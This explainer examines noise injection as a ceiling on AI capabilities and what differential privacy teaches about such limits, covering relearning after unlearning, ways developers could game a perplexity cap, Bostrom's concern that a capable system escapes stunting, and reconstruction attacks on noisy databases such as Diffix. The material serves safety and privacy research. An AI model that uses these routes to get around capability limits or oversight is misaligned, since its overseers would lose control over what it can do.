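# Adding noise to limit what an AI model can do, and what differential privacy shows about the limits

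## What it means to cap a model's abilities with noise

Noise injection is the deliberate addition of random numbers to a computation. Statisticians use it to publish figures about a population without exposing the people in it, and machine-learning engineers use small amounts of it to keep models from memorising their training examples. Some researchers have proposed using it to create a capability ceiling, which is a deliberate upper limit on what an AI model can do, in general or in one subject. They hope that noise in the right place could stop a model from helping with one dangerous task, such as designing a nerve agent, while leaving it useful for the rest of chemistry. Whether it can do so reliably depends a good deal on where the noise is added and who is trying to get around it.

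Setting a ceiling on a model's abilities is difficult because dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) describes a case from drug discovery. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had a model that searched for drug candidates and penalised toxicity. They turned the penalty into a reward and steered the model towards compounds resembling VX, a chemical warfare agent. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds with a higher predicted toxicity than VX. For safety reasons, they did not test the predictions in a laboratory. The model dealt with toxicity because chemists have to know what is poisonous in order to avoid it. Knowledge that serves both harmful and beneficial ends is called dual-use knowledge. A ceiling also has to suppress inferences like the new compounds,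 which are conclusions that someone can reach from a model or dataset whether or not anyone ever wrote them down there.

### Where the noise can go

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text, called the training data, and compares its predictions with the tokens that come next. For each batch of text, the software calculates a gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a pretrained model, using a much smaller and more specific set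 of examples.

After training, the model processes a user's text, called the prompt, layer by layer. The numbers each layer passes to the next are called activations. The model then produces a list of probabilities for the next token, and the software draws from such lists to generate the output one token at a time.

Randomness can enter at every one of these points. Someone can falsify measurements or swap words in the training data, which damages every model that learns from it. Noise can also be added to the gradients, where it points in a new direction at each step and largely cancels out, while a steady pull from the data adds up. Suppose the pull on some weight is 0.02 per step and the noise has a typical size of 0.1. After 25 steps, both have accumulated to about 0.5. After 2,500 steps, the pull has reached 50 and the noise only about 5. The model therefore still learns facts that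 recur throughout the data but tends to miss rare ones, so gradient noise is poorly suited to blocking dangerous knowledge that appears in every textbook.

Noise in the finished weights disturbs everything the model computes from then on. Noise in the prompt or the activations disturbs a single answer, and is usually drawn afresh for each request. Noise in the output changes only what the user sees. The model computes its answer as before, and the operator then blurs it or swaps it for another at random.

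### General, targeted and user-dependent ceilings

A general ceiling makes a model worse at everything. It is easy to build, since enough noise in the weights will ruin any model, but people rarely want one. If noise keeps a model from planning a chemical synthesis by destroying its ability to do arithmetic, the model also becomes useless to a pharmacist.

A targeted ceiling lowers ability in one subject only. Campbell and colleagues write the aim as an inequality:

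E[(f̂ − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f̂ − y)² | s = 0]

Here y is the true value of some chemical property, f̂ is the model's prediction of it, and s is 1 for sensitive compounds and 0 for the rest. The model's average squared error should be far larger on the sensitive compounds than on the others. It is easy to raise the error on sensitive compounds but harder to keep it low on the rest. How low it can stay depends on entanglement, the degree to which harmful and useful knowledge rest on the same facts or the same parts of a model. Functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule much of its behaviour, are an obvious example in chemistry. As Campbell and colleagues point out, a group that contributes to toxicity in one molecule may be crucial in a non-toxic one.

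A user-dependent ceiling limits a model's abilities more for some people than for others. A vetted biosecurity laboratory, for example, may need knowledge of virology that a member of the public should not get. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experimental model with a removable compartment for each of four dual-use subjects, so that one training run yields 16 versions. The company acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Noise added while the model is running allows something similar, because the operator can choose the amount for each account. Noise added to the training data or the gradients gives everyone the same degraded model, and a version without the noise for the laboratory would need a second training run.

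### Who is trying to get round it

Some adversaries can only query the model through a website or an API. They can read its outputs, rephrase their questions and ask again. The operator can count their queries, add noise to each reply and close their accounts.

The other sort holds the weights and can train them further. This includes anyone at all if the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public to download and change, and a thief or an insider if the model is closed. If the operator's software adds the noise at run time, a weight holder can simply delete the line of code that adds it. Campbell and colleagues make the same point about content filters on a user's own hardware. Noise in the weights themselves is harder to remove, but the weight holder can try fine-tuning it away. Recovering a suppressed ability through a little further training is called relearning, and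 it has already defeated other methods. One such method is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a subject. In Anthropic's experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning easily restored what an unlearning technique had only suppressed.

In chemistry, someone can also skip the model and use the dataset to train their own, because capable models in that field are small enough to train on consumer hardware. Campbell and colleagues therefore add noise to the data rather than to any one model. They hope to stop people with low or moderate resources, but they do not expect to stop states, which may be able to rebuild the data themselves.

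### Two benchmarks

Researchers experimenting on language models need to measure both the knowledge that should be removed and the knowledge that should stay. They commonly measure the first with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the Center for AI Safety and its partners released in 2024. It is a proxy because the question writers left out the dangerous details and covered closely related background knowledge instead, so a high score suggests but does not demonstrate that a model could help with a weapon.

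Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. Over that many questions, luck moves a guesser's score by roughly 0.7 percentage points either way, so 26% is indistinguishable from guessing. A score near 25% means that the model fails to pick the right option under the conditions of the test, but the facts may still be recoverable from its weights. A score well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can avoid right answers that consistently only if something in it still identifies them.

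MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) dates from 2020 and tests general knowledge across 57 subjects in the same four-option format. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it that year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, while GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical maximum near 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores. MMLU is no longer useful for ranking the leading models, but it still works for before-and-after comparisons on the smaller models that researchers use to test ceilings.

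Both scores need a correction for guessing. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest will score 25 + 75k percent, so GPT-3's 43.9% corresponds to answering about a quarter of the questions without guessing. A method that lowers the WMDP score from 60% to 30% has removed six-sevenths of the detectable knowledge, because the margin above chance has fallen from 35 points to 5.

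### Five tests for a ceiling

Two scores are not enough to tell whether a method reliably limits a model's abilities or is only an inconvenience. Five questions help make that distinction, and they apply to noise and to other methods of limiting those abilities.

1. What does the method guarantee? Differential privacy, for one, comes with a proof that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by only a bounded factor. Where there is no proof of what a change prevents, making outputs worse is ad hoc degradation: the model did badly on the questions that somebody tried, and the rest is hope.
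2. How selective is it? The usual evidence is a large fall on WMDP beside a small one on MMLU. An average over 57 subjects can hide a good deal, though. MMLU has a virology section, and that is where the collateral damage from a ceiling on bioweapons would turn up first.
3. What does it cost? The bill may come as lost accuracy, as extra computing, or as honest users who get a useless answer.
4. Does it survive many questions? If each reply carries fresh, independent noise, the average of a hundred replies has a tenth of the noise of one.
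5. Does it survive further training? For an open-weight model this may be the only test that counts, and the result means little without the amount of data and computing that the attacker had to spend.

### From "stunting" to agreed limits

The idea of making an AI system safer by making it less capable predates today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this stunting, which means limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. A system stunted too little may be clever enough to escape its limits, while one stunted too much would be useless. Bostrom was not reassured by withholding information either, because a sufficiently capable system might work out a great deal from very little. For example, it could infer things about its makers and the outside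 world from its own source code or the physical traits of its circuits.

Much the same worry applies to noise. Noise weakens the evidence for a conclusion, and a better reasoner needs less evidence, so an amount of noise that stops one model may not stop its successor. Campbell and colleagues raise a milder form of this concern when they object to simply deleting harmful compounds from a dataset, because an accurate model can extrapolate to molecules it never saw.

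A proposal for ceilings came from within the industry in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended for comparing developers eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which also published the company's own figures. Perplexity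 is the exponential of the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a pretrained model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the right one, has a perplexity of 10.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on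 Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, so a cap on loss could have blocked it and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan wrote that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". He would rather combine an index of ability after all training with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

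This repeats the fifth test on the scale of a whole industry, with further training raising ability while the capped number stayed the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a trend to 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that, with perplexity held constant, they still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the result transfers to closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think a cap would be worth having as one measure among several.

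They also warn that developers could game it. A model that never produces the letter Z can be extremely capable, yet its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. Noise would work nearly as well. Suppose a developer alters the final probabilities so that half the time the next token is drawn at random from the entire vocabulary. The probability of each correct token falls by about half, and perplexity roughly doubles. But the tokens stay in the same order from most to least likely, so anyone who can read the probabilities and always picks the most likely token gets exactly the same text as before.

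## How differential privacy sets the amount of noise

The simplest example of noise that hides one fact and keeps another comes from survey research. Many people lie or refuse to answer when an interviewer asks about an embarrassing or illegal habit, and the interviewer has little way of knowing how much the lies have shifted the result. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed that the interviewee spin a spinner out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether it landed on the group that he or she belonged to.

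A version with coins is easier to follow. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. People with the habit therefore say yes three-quarters of the time, and everybody else a quarter of the time. Suppose 300 people out of 1,000 have the habit. On average 225 of them will say yes, along with 175 of the other 700, which makes 400. The interviewer knows the rules and can work backwards from that 40%:

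(0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30

A yes doesn't prove that a person has the habit, because 175 of the 400 yeses came from people without it. But a yes is still evidence. Someone who had put the chance that a particular person has the habit at 30% should raise it to 225/400, or about 56%, after hearing a yes.

The noise makes the survey less precise. Warner calculated that if half the population has the habit and each answer is true with probability 0.75, as with the coins, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 honest direct answers. But direct answers to such questions are often dishonest. In one of his examples, 60% of the population belongs to the sensitive group and a tenth of its members deny it. With 1,000 respondents and answers that are true with probability 0.8, the randomised survey's mean squared error is 18% of the direct survey's. With probability 0.6, it is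 62% larger than the direct survey's, and with probability 0.5 the answers carry no information. These figures assume that everyone who uses the spinner follows the rules.

### The definition

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) later gave a rule for how much noise to add to any numerical function of a dataset. In its setting, a trusted curator holds the true records, computes the answer to a question and adds noise before releasing it. The paper called its privacy standard ε-indistinguishability. Dwork's *Differential Privacy*, published the same year, introduced the name "differential privacy" and proposed the standard as a measure of the extra risk that people run by being in a database.

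Two datasets are neighbours if one contains exactly one record more than the other. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 permits a change of about 10%. The 2006 paper compared datasets in which one record had a different value, while the journal version (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) switched to adding or removing a record. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so ε for a replacement is at most twice ε for an addition or removal. The coin survey satisfies the older definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, because a person with the habit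 is three times as likely to answer yes as a person without it.

A computation without randomness can meet this standard only if it ignores the data. ε also cannot be negligible, although the equivalent quantity in cryptography usually is. Removing records one at a time turns a dataset of 10,000 people into an empty one in 10,000 steps. If ε is far below 1/10,000, all those steps together hardly change the output, and an output that is nearly the same for a full dataset and an empty one is useless.

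An allowance δ above zero can let some records be published in full. A curator who publishes each record with probability δ and keeps the rest secret satisfies the inequality even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ at one in a million, the curator will expose one person on average. Dwork and colleagues call this a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable, and they want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Setting δ to zero gives the stricter form, pure differential privacy, which rules the lottery out.

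### What an observer can learn

Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on belief. Suppose an observer sees an output and wonders whether a certain record was in the dataset. If nothing else about the dataset depends on the answer, then

odds after = odds before × Pr[output | record in] / Pr[output | record out]

With pure differential privacy, the last fraction lies between e^−ε and e^ε, so the observer's odds can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.5, that factor is 1.65. An observer who started at 50% will end between 38% and 62%, and one who started at 1% can reach only about 1.6%. If δ is above zero, rare outputs can move the odds further.

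An equivalent limit applies to statistical tests. If a test indicates that the record is present in 5% of cases where it is absent, it can do so in at most 5% × 1.65, or 8.2%, of cases where it is present. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) worked out interpretations in terms of both beliefs and tests for the main versions of differential privacy. Most of them worked at the US Census Bureau, and they wanted to interpret the protection in the redistricting data that the Bureau had released from the 2020 census.

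### Sensitivity and Laplace noise

Exact counts over thousands of people can reveal information about one of them, as Dwork and Roth (2014) show in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. If an observer learns how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it, subtracting the second count from the first reveals whether Mr X has it. To prevent this, the noise must be large enough to blur the difference that one person makes.

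Sensitivity measures that difference. For a function f that returns a single number, it is the largest possible gap between neighbours:

S(f) = max |f(x) − f(x′)|

Sensitivity is the largest change in the answer between any two possible neighbouring datasets, whatever the real dataset contains. A count has sensitivity 1. A total of incomes has no finite sensitivity until the curator caps each income, and a cap of $200,000 gives it a sensitivity of 200,000. If the answer is a list of numbers, the simplest version of sensitivity adds up the sizes of the changes in all of them. A table that counts people by age band has sensitivity 1, however many bands there are, because each person falls into only one. Earlier methods needed more noise in every band as the number of bands grew.

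The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is e^(−|y|/b) / 2b, where b is the scale, and its standard deviation is √2 times b. (The 2006 paper gave the standard deviation as b itself, a slip that the journal version corrects.) The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds a random draw with scale

b = S(f) / ε

ε is a policy choice, while the sensitivity comes from the question. The number of records appears nowhere in the formula.

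The sickle cell count has a sensitivity of 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Suppose an observer already knows of 99 people in the database with the trait and wants to know whether Mr X is the hundredth. The curator publishes 103. If the true count is 100, the noise was 3, which has a density of e^(−1.5)/4, or 0.056. If the true count is 99, the noise was 4, which has a density of e^(−2)/4, or 0.034. The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second. Any published number above 100, even 150, raises the odds that Mr X is the hundredth by that same factor, and any number below 99 lowers them by it. Numbers between 99 and 100 change the odds by less.

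For a count, the choice of ε works out as follows:

| ε | Laplace scale | Standard deviation | 95% of answers fall within | Largest change in odds | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 14.1 | ±30 | ×1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | ±6 | ×1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | ±3 | ×2.72 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | ±1 | ×20.1 | 95% |

Noise distorts small counts more than large ones. With ε = 0.5 and a true count of 10,000, the published figure will usually lie between 9,994 and 10,006, a difference that would affect hardly any decision. With a true count of 3, it will usually lie between −3 and 9. It will be negative about 11% of the time, and an analyst trying to tell a count of 3 from a count of 0 will be wrong about 24% of the time. The published figure is therefore little use for detecting a rare disease with three patients in a county. University of Washington's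 *Lecture 26 differential privacy* lists as a difficulty that the method hides the contribution of small groups by design, and that nobody has an easy way to hide individuals without also losing minorities.

The amount of noise also depends on where it is added. If 10,000 people randomise their own answers with coins, the estimated total has an error with a standard deviation of about 87. If a trusted curator collects true answers and adds Laplace noise to the total at the same ε of 1.1, the standard deviation is about 1.3. The coins add more error because they also protect people from the curator.

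### Gaussian noise

Some releases contain many numbers that all depend on the same person. For these, curators often use noise from the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For ε below 1, Dwork and Roth give a sufficient standard deviation:

σ = S₂(f) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here S₂ measures one record's influence as a straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. For a single count with ε = 0.5 and δ at one in a million, σ is about 10.6, nearly four times the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. If the curator instead releases 10,000 counts and one person could appear in all of them, the changes add up to a sensitivity of 10,000, and the Laplace noise on each count would need a standard deviation of about 28,000. The straight-line distance is only √10,000, or 100, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 1,060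 is enough. This saving is decisive when training a language model with differential privacy, which adds noise to gradients with millions or billions of entries.

Gaussian noise needs a δ above zero because its tails fall away too fast. A shift of 1 in the true answer changes the density by a factor that keeps growing with distance from the centre. In the single-count example, the factor exceeds 1.65 once the published figure is about 56 above the true one. δ covers such cases, which are more than five standard deviations out and happen less than once in ten million releases.

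### Outside knowledge and later processing

Older methods of protecting data often failed because somebody knew more than the publisher had assumed. Removing names, for example, left details that could still identify people. Dwork and Roth describe how a researcher found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in an "anonymised" dataset by matching it with the public voter roll. Netflix released film ratings without names, and researchers identified some subscribers from their reviews on the Internet Movie Database.

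Differential privacy makes no assumption about what an adversary already knows about the data. The inequality has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the two that an adversary who knows every record but one still has to choose between. In the sickle cell example, the observer knew about the other 99 people and still could not move the odds on Mr X by more than a factor of 1.65. The bound also holds for an adversary with unlimited computing power, because it limits the strength of the evidence itself. Greater intelligence therefore does not help the adversary get past the bound, although Bostrom feared that it would defeat attempts to withhold information.

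The random draw itself has to stay secret. DRZE's *Randomized response*, an explainer from a German bioethics centre, describes a survey on doping that used birthdays in place of coins. Participants whose mothers were born between January and April answered yes whether or not they had doped. The scientists did not know the birthdays, so a yes told them little about any one participant. But a teammate who knew that someone's mother was born in June could have read that person's yes as an admission. The design also fails the definition of differential privacy because someone who has doped and follows the rules never says no. A no is therefore infinitely more likely from a clean participant, which no finite ε allows.

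The other property is that if M is differentially private and g is any computation on its output that does not use the raw records, then g(M(x)) is differentially private with the same ε and δ. Dwork and colleagues prove this. Suppose g rounds the published count to the nearest ten. The rounded figure is 100 exactly when the published count lies between 95 and 105, and the definition already bounds the probability of every such range. If g uses randomness of its own, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of its random choices. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, call this "post-processing immunity" and count it among the definition's inherent properties.

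The curator can also post-process a noisy answer, for example by replacing a count of −2 with zero, without weakening the protection. An adversary can't weaken it this way either, because no filter applied to the answer can reveal more about a single record than the guarantee allows. Ad hoc degradation has no such guarantee, so an adversary can undo the random tokens mixed into a model's probabilities by always picking the most likely token. Fine-tuning is also post-processing, so an attacker who downloads the weights of a model trained with differential privacy and trains them further still cannot get more out of them about any one training record than ε and δ allow. The protection does weaken as more noisy answers are computed from the raw records.

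### Calibrated to one record

All of these guarantees concern the influence of one record, and "calibrating" in the 2006 title means setting the noise according to that influence. The noise scale, S(f)/ε, doesn't depend on what the record is about or what harm a conclusion might do. A count of tea drinkers and a count of compounds that resemble VX both have sensitivity 1, so they get the same noise at the same ε.

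The curator also has to decide what counts as one record. It might be a person, a document or, in a social network, a link between two people. Suppose a company counts each message as a record and sets ε = 0.5, and one customer has written 50 messages. Each message can change the odds by at most a factor of 1.65, but the 50 together could change them by a factor of up to e^25, or about 70 billion, which is no protection in practice. To protect the whole customer as well as it protected one message, the company would need to divide ε by 50, and a count of messages would then need Laplace noise with a scale of 100 instead of 2. The limit also weakens in this way for a fact that many people's records support, such as the link between smoking and cancer, and differential privacy is designed to let such facts be learned.

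## What repeated questions do to the protection

Suppose a curator answers the same question many times and draws fresh noise for each answer. Some answers will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when somebody averages them. If the draws are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a typical error of about σ/√n. For example, averaging ten thousand answers reduces a typical error of 100 to about 1.

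In the sickle cell example, with ε = 0.5, the noise had a standard deviation of 2.8, so an observer could hardly tell from one published count whether 99 people had the trait or 100. The average of 100 such counts has a standard deviation of 0.28. An observer who picks whichever of 99 and 100 is nearer to that average will be wrong about Mr X only about 4% of the time.

Even if the curator stores the first answer and repeats it, the observer can get a new estimate by asking how many men have the trait and how many women have it, and adding the two. Splitting the same people by age or by town gives further estimates with fresh noise. The curator could check each new question against the earlier ones and refuse the dangerous ones, but Dwork and Roth object that a refusal can itself disclose something. With a rich enough query language, there may also be no procedure for deciding whether two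 questions together single out one person.

### How budgets add up

With differential privacy, the curator can instead keep a running total of the privacy loss the answers allow. If each of two answers can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^0.1, together they can multiply them by at most e^0.2. This rule is called basic composition, and under it the ε values of all the answers add up, as do the δ values. One hundred answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. The rule holds even if the observer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

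The sum is pessimistic, because it assumes that every answer moves the odds as far as possible in the same direction. Even if Mr X has the trait, some of the noisy counts will come out low and point the other way. The evidence therefore builds up like a random walk with a slight drift. The advanced composition theorem uses this to give a smaller total for k answers:

ε_total = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

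The first term allows for unlucky swings and the second for the drift. In return, the curator accepts an extra allowance δ′ for rare cases in which the loss is larger. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05. The total is about 6.3, which lowers the factor on the odds from 22,000 to about 550.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
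| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 |

For up to 34 answers, the plain sum is the smaller of the two, and the curator can use whichever is better. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked out the exact limit and constructed a sequence of mechanisms that reaches it, so no formula can guarantee less leakage in every case.

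A curator can also set the total ε first and divide it among the questions. With a total of ε = 1 for 100 counts, the basic rule allows 0.01 for each, so the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 141. An observer who asks one question 100 times and averages the answers gets an error of about 14, whereas a single answer using the whole total would have had an error of about 1.4. Once the total is used up, the curator has to stop answering permanently, because the observer still has the earlier answers.

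### Rebuilding a dataset from noisy answers

The composition rules set an upper limit on what an observer could learn. They don't show whether an attacker could really learn that much from a system whose operator ignores them. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim settled that question in 2003, three years before differential privacy was defined, with two attacks that *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains.

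Suppose an attacker knows everything about the 100 people in a database except whether each has a certain trait. For every possible group of these people, the attacker asks how many have the trait, and every answer is within 5 of the true count. The attacker then looks for any list of 100 yes-or-no guesses that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one exists, because the true list fits.

Any list that fits the answers must be mostly right. Suppose a list has "no" for 11 people who have the trait. One of the questions was about exactly those 11. The true count is 11 and the count from the list is 0, so no answer can be within 5 of both. A list that fits can therefore be wrong about at most 10 people who have the trait and, by the same reasoning, at most 10 who don't. The attacker gets at least 80 of the 100 right, even though each answer could be off by up to 5% of the database.

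This attack needs 2^100 questions, about 10^30, so nobody can carry it out. The other attack needs far fewer questions, roughly in proportion to the number of people, n, but it works only if the errors are well below √n. The attacker asks about random groups, then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of inequalities, to assign each person a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers fit the answers. The attacker then rounds each number to 0 or 1 to guess that person's value.

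*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives a version of the attack with explicit constants. For a dataset of n people, the attacker asks 2n specially chosen questions. If no answer is off by more than E, the attacker gets at most 16E²/n of the secrets wrong, which is 4% for a million people and errors of up to 50.

More questions require more noise. To protect a database of n people against m random questions, the error must be at least on the order of √(n · log(m/n)). This is near √n when m is a small multiple of n, and near n when the attacker can ask every possible question. An error of √n is 1,000 in a database of a million people, or 0.1%, which few users of statistics would mind, but it is 10% in a database of 100.

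Dwork and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a "noisy table" that gives accurate answers to whatever questions people later think of, so the curator has to choose which questions to answer accurately. More generally, overly accurate answers to too many questions "will destroy privacy in a spectacular way", a result Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. It applies to every technique for protecting data, not only differential privacy.

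Adding enough noise to prevent reconstruction does not guarantee privacy. For example, a curator could pick half the records at random and compute every answer from those alone. Nobody could reconstruct the other half, but the people in the chosen half might lose all their privacy. Differential privacy prevents this as well as reconstruction, and according to Dwork and colleagues, the error it requires matches the limits that known attacks impose.

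### GPS and the shared error

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States used to add errors to its public GPS signals so that adversaries could not use them to guide weapons. The military's signals were more accurate, so the policy was a user-dependent ceiling on a dual-use technology. According to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000), civilian GPS was accurate to within 100 metres with the deliberate errors and within 12 metres without them, more than 95% of the time.

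The errors came from the satellites, so nearby receivers got almost the same errors. A reference station at a precisely surveyed spot could measure the error by comparing the signals with its known position, then broadcast it for every receiver in range to subtract. This method, called differential GPS, was accurate to between 1 and 3 metres. The US Coast Guard ran such a network for shipping, which removed an error that another part of the government had added.

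According to the official GPS page *Selective Availability*, ending the policy would hardly change the accuracy of differential GPS, although the stations might not need to send corrections as often. The corrections must therefore already have been removing nearly all of the deliberate error. Users near a station didn't need to average repeated readings, because the station's known position let it measure the error for all of them. Anyone without a reference station in range faced the full error, including hikers and trucking companies as well as adversaries.

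President Clinton ended Selective Availability at midnight on 1 May 2000 and promised civilians positions up to ten times more accurate (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). The government did not bring it back after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without it. The military chose instead to develop ways of denying GPS in a particular region, which Selective Availability could not do because it degraded the signal worldwide.

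### Diffix and noise that depends on the data

Diffix was a commercial system that stood between an analyst and a confidential database and added noise to each count. Its vendor, Aircloak, promised an unlimited number of questions with very little error. Analysts could have averaged out fresh noise by repeating a question, so the designers made the noise "sticky". A question such as "how many men aged 37 live in this ZIP code?" contains three conditions, and Diffix added separate layers of noise for each. As *Diffix-Birch* (2018) explains, a static layer depends only on the condition, so asking again produces the same noise. A dynamic layer also depends on which people the question covers, to stop analysts from isolating a person by subtracting one count from another.

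Sticky noise blocks simple averaging but not reconstruction, which uses a different question each time. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried the attack during a public contest in which Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for breaking the system. They already knew the client numbers in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, and they wanted to find out which loans had a particular status.

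Each extra condition in a question added noise, so the researchers needed a way to ask about random groups without a long list of conditions. They multiplied each client number by a prime, raised the result to some power, and included the client if a certain digit had the right value. This let them pick out a group that was random enough with one short condition. They asked 3,500 questions about a range of client numbers containing 73 loans, and the answers had noise with a standard deviation of 4. The linear program recovered the status of all 73 loans correctly, and it did the same for three other ranges with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

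The noise was too small for that many questions, since √73 is about 8.5 and √142 about 12. In simulations with 100 records and 2,550 questions, average accuracy stayed above 99% until the noise's standard deviation reached 5, and above 95% until it reached 7. Each linear program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) found in *When the Signal is in the Noise* that the dynamic layers themselves leaked information. Suppose an attacker knows five facts about Bob that together fit nobody else in the database, and wants to learn whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many HIV-negative people match Bob on the four facts other than his age, then repeats the question but excludes people of Bob's age.

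If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the two groups are identical and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one count from the other. If he doesn't have HIV, he is in the first group only, so the dynamic noise changes between the two questions. By the system's formula, the gap between the answers has a standard deviation of about 1.4 if Bob has HIV and 3.5 if he doesn't. The attacker can leave out a different fact to get another such pair of questions and more evidence.

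A more practical version of the attack adds dummy conditions that don't change the groups but add new layers of noise, so the attacker can repeat the comparison. On four real datasets, it inferred the secret attribute of at least 93% of the people, with an accuracy between 93.3% and 97.1% and a median of 304 questions per person. A variant that used fewer questions, at most 32 per person, covered 55.4% of the people with an accuracy of 91.7%. A cap on the number of questions would therefore not have protected the data in Diffix, because a cap helps only if the leakage from each answer has a known limit, which Diffix lacked.

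Aircloak said it had fixed both weaknesses, partly by restricting what analysts could ask. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that does not let an attacker specify which people an answer covers. A variant of the reconstruction attack remains possible if the table has a text column with largely random characters, such as a serial number, and the attacker knows its values. Gadotti and colleagues think a system without a proof can be adequate if the operator adds other defences and keeps it open to audit. They do not conclude that everyone should switch to differential privacy, which they consider hard to implement and often too damaging to accuracy.

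### Record swapping and the US census

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a person's answers, but states need counts for very small areas to draw electoral districts. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau used swapping to protect people's answers. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, it selected households in small areas, where people are easiest to recognise, and exchanged their records with those of other households before computing the statistics. It kept the details secret to make attacks harder to design.

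Swapping was meant to keep anyone who spotted an unusual family in one block's figures from being sure that the family lived there. But the Bureau then computed its tables from the swapped file without adding noise. Each entry is therefore an exact equation about the records in that file, and someone with enough equations can rebuild the file. Any household whose record was not swapped appears unchanged in the rebuilt file.

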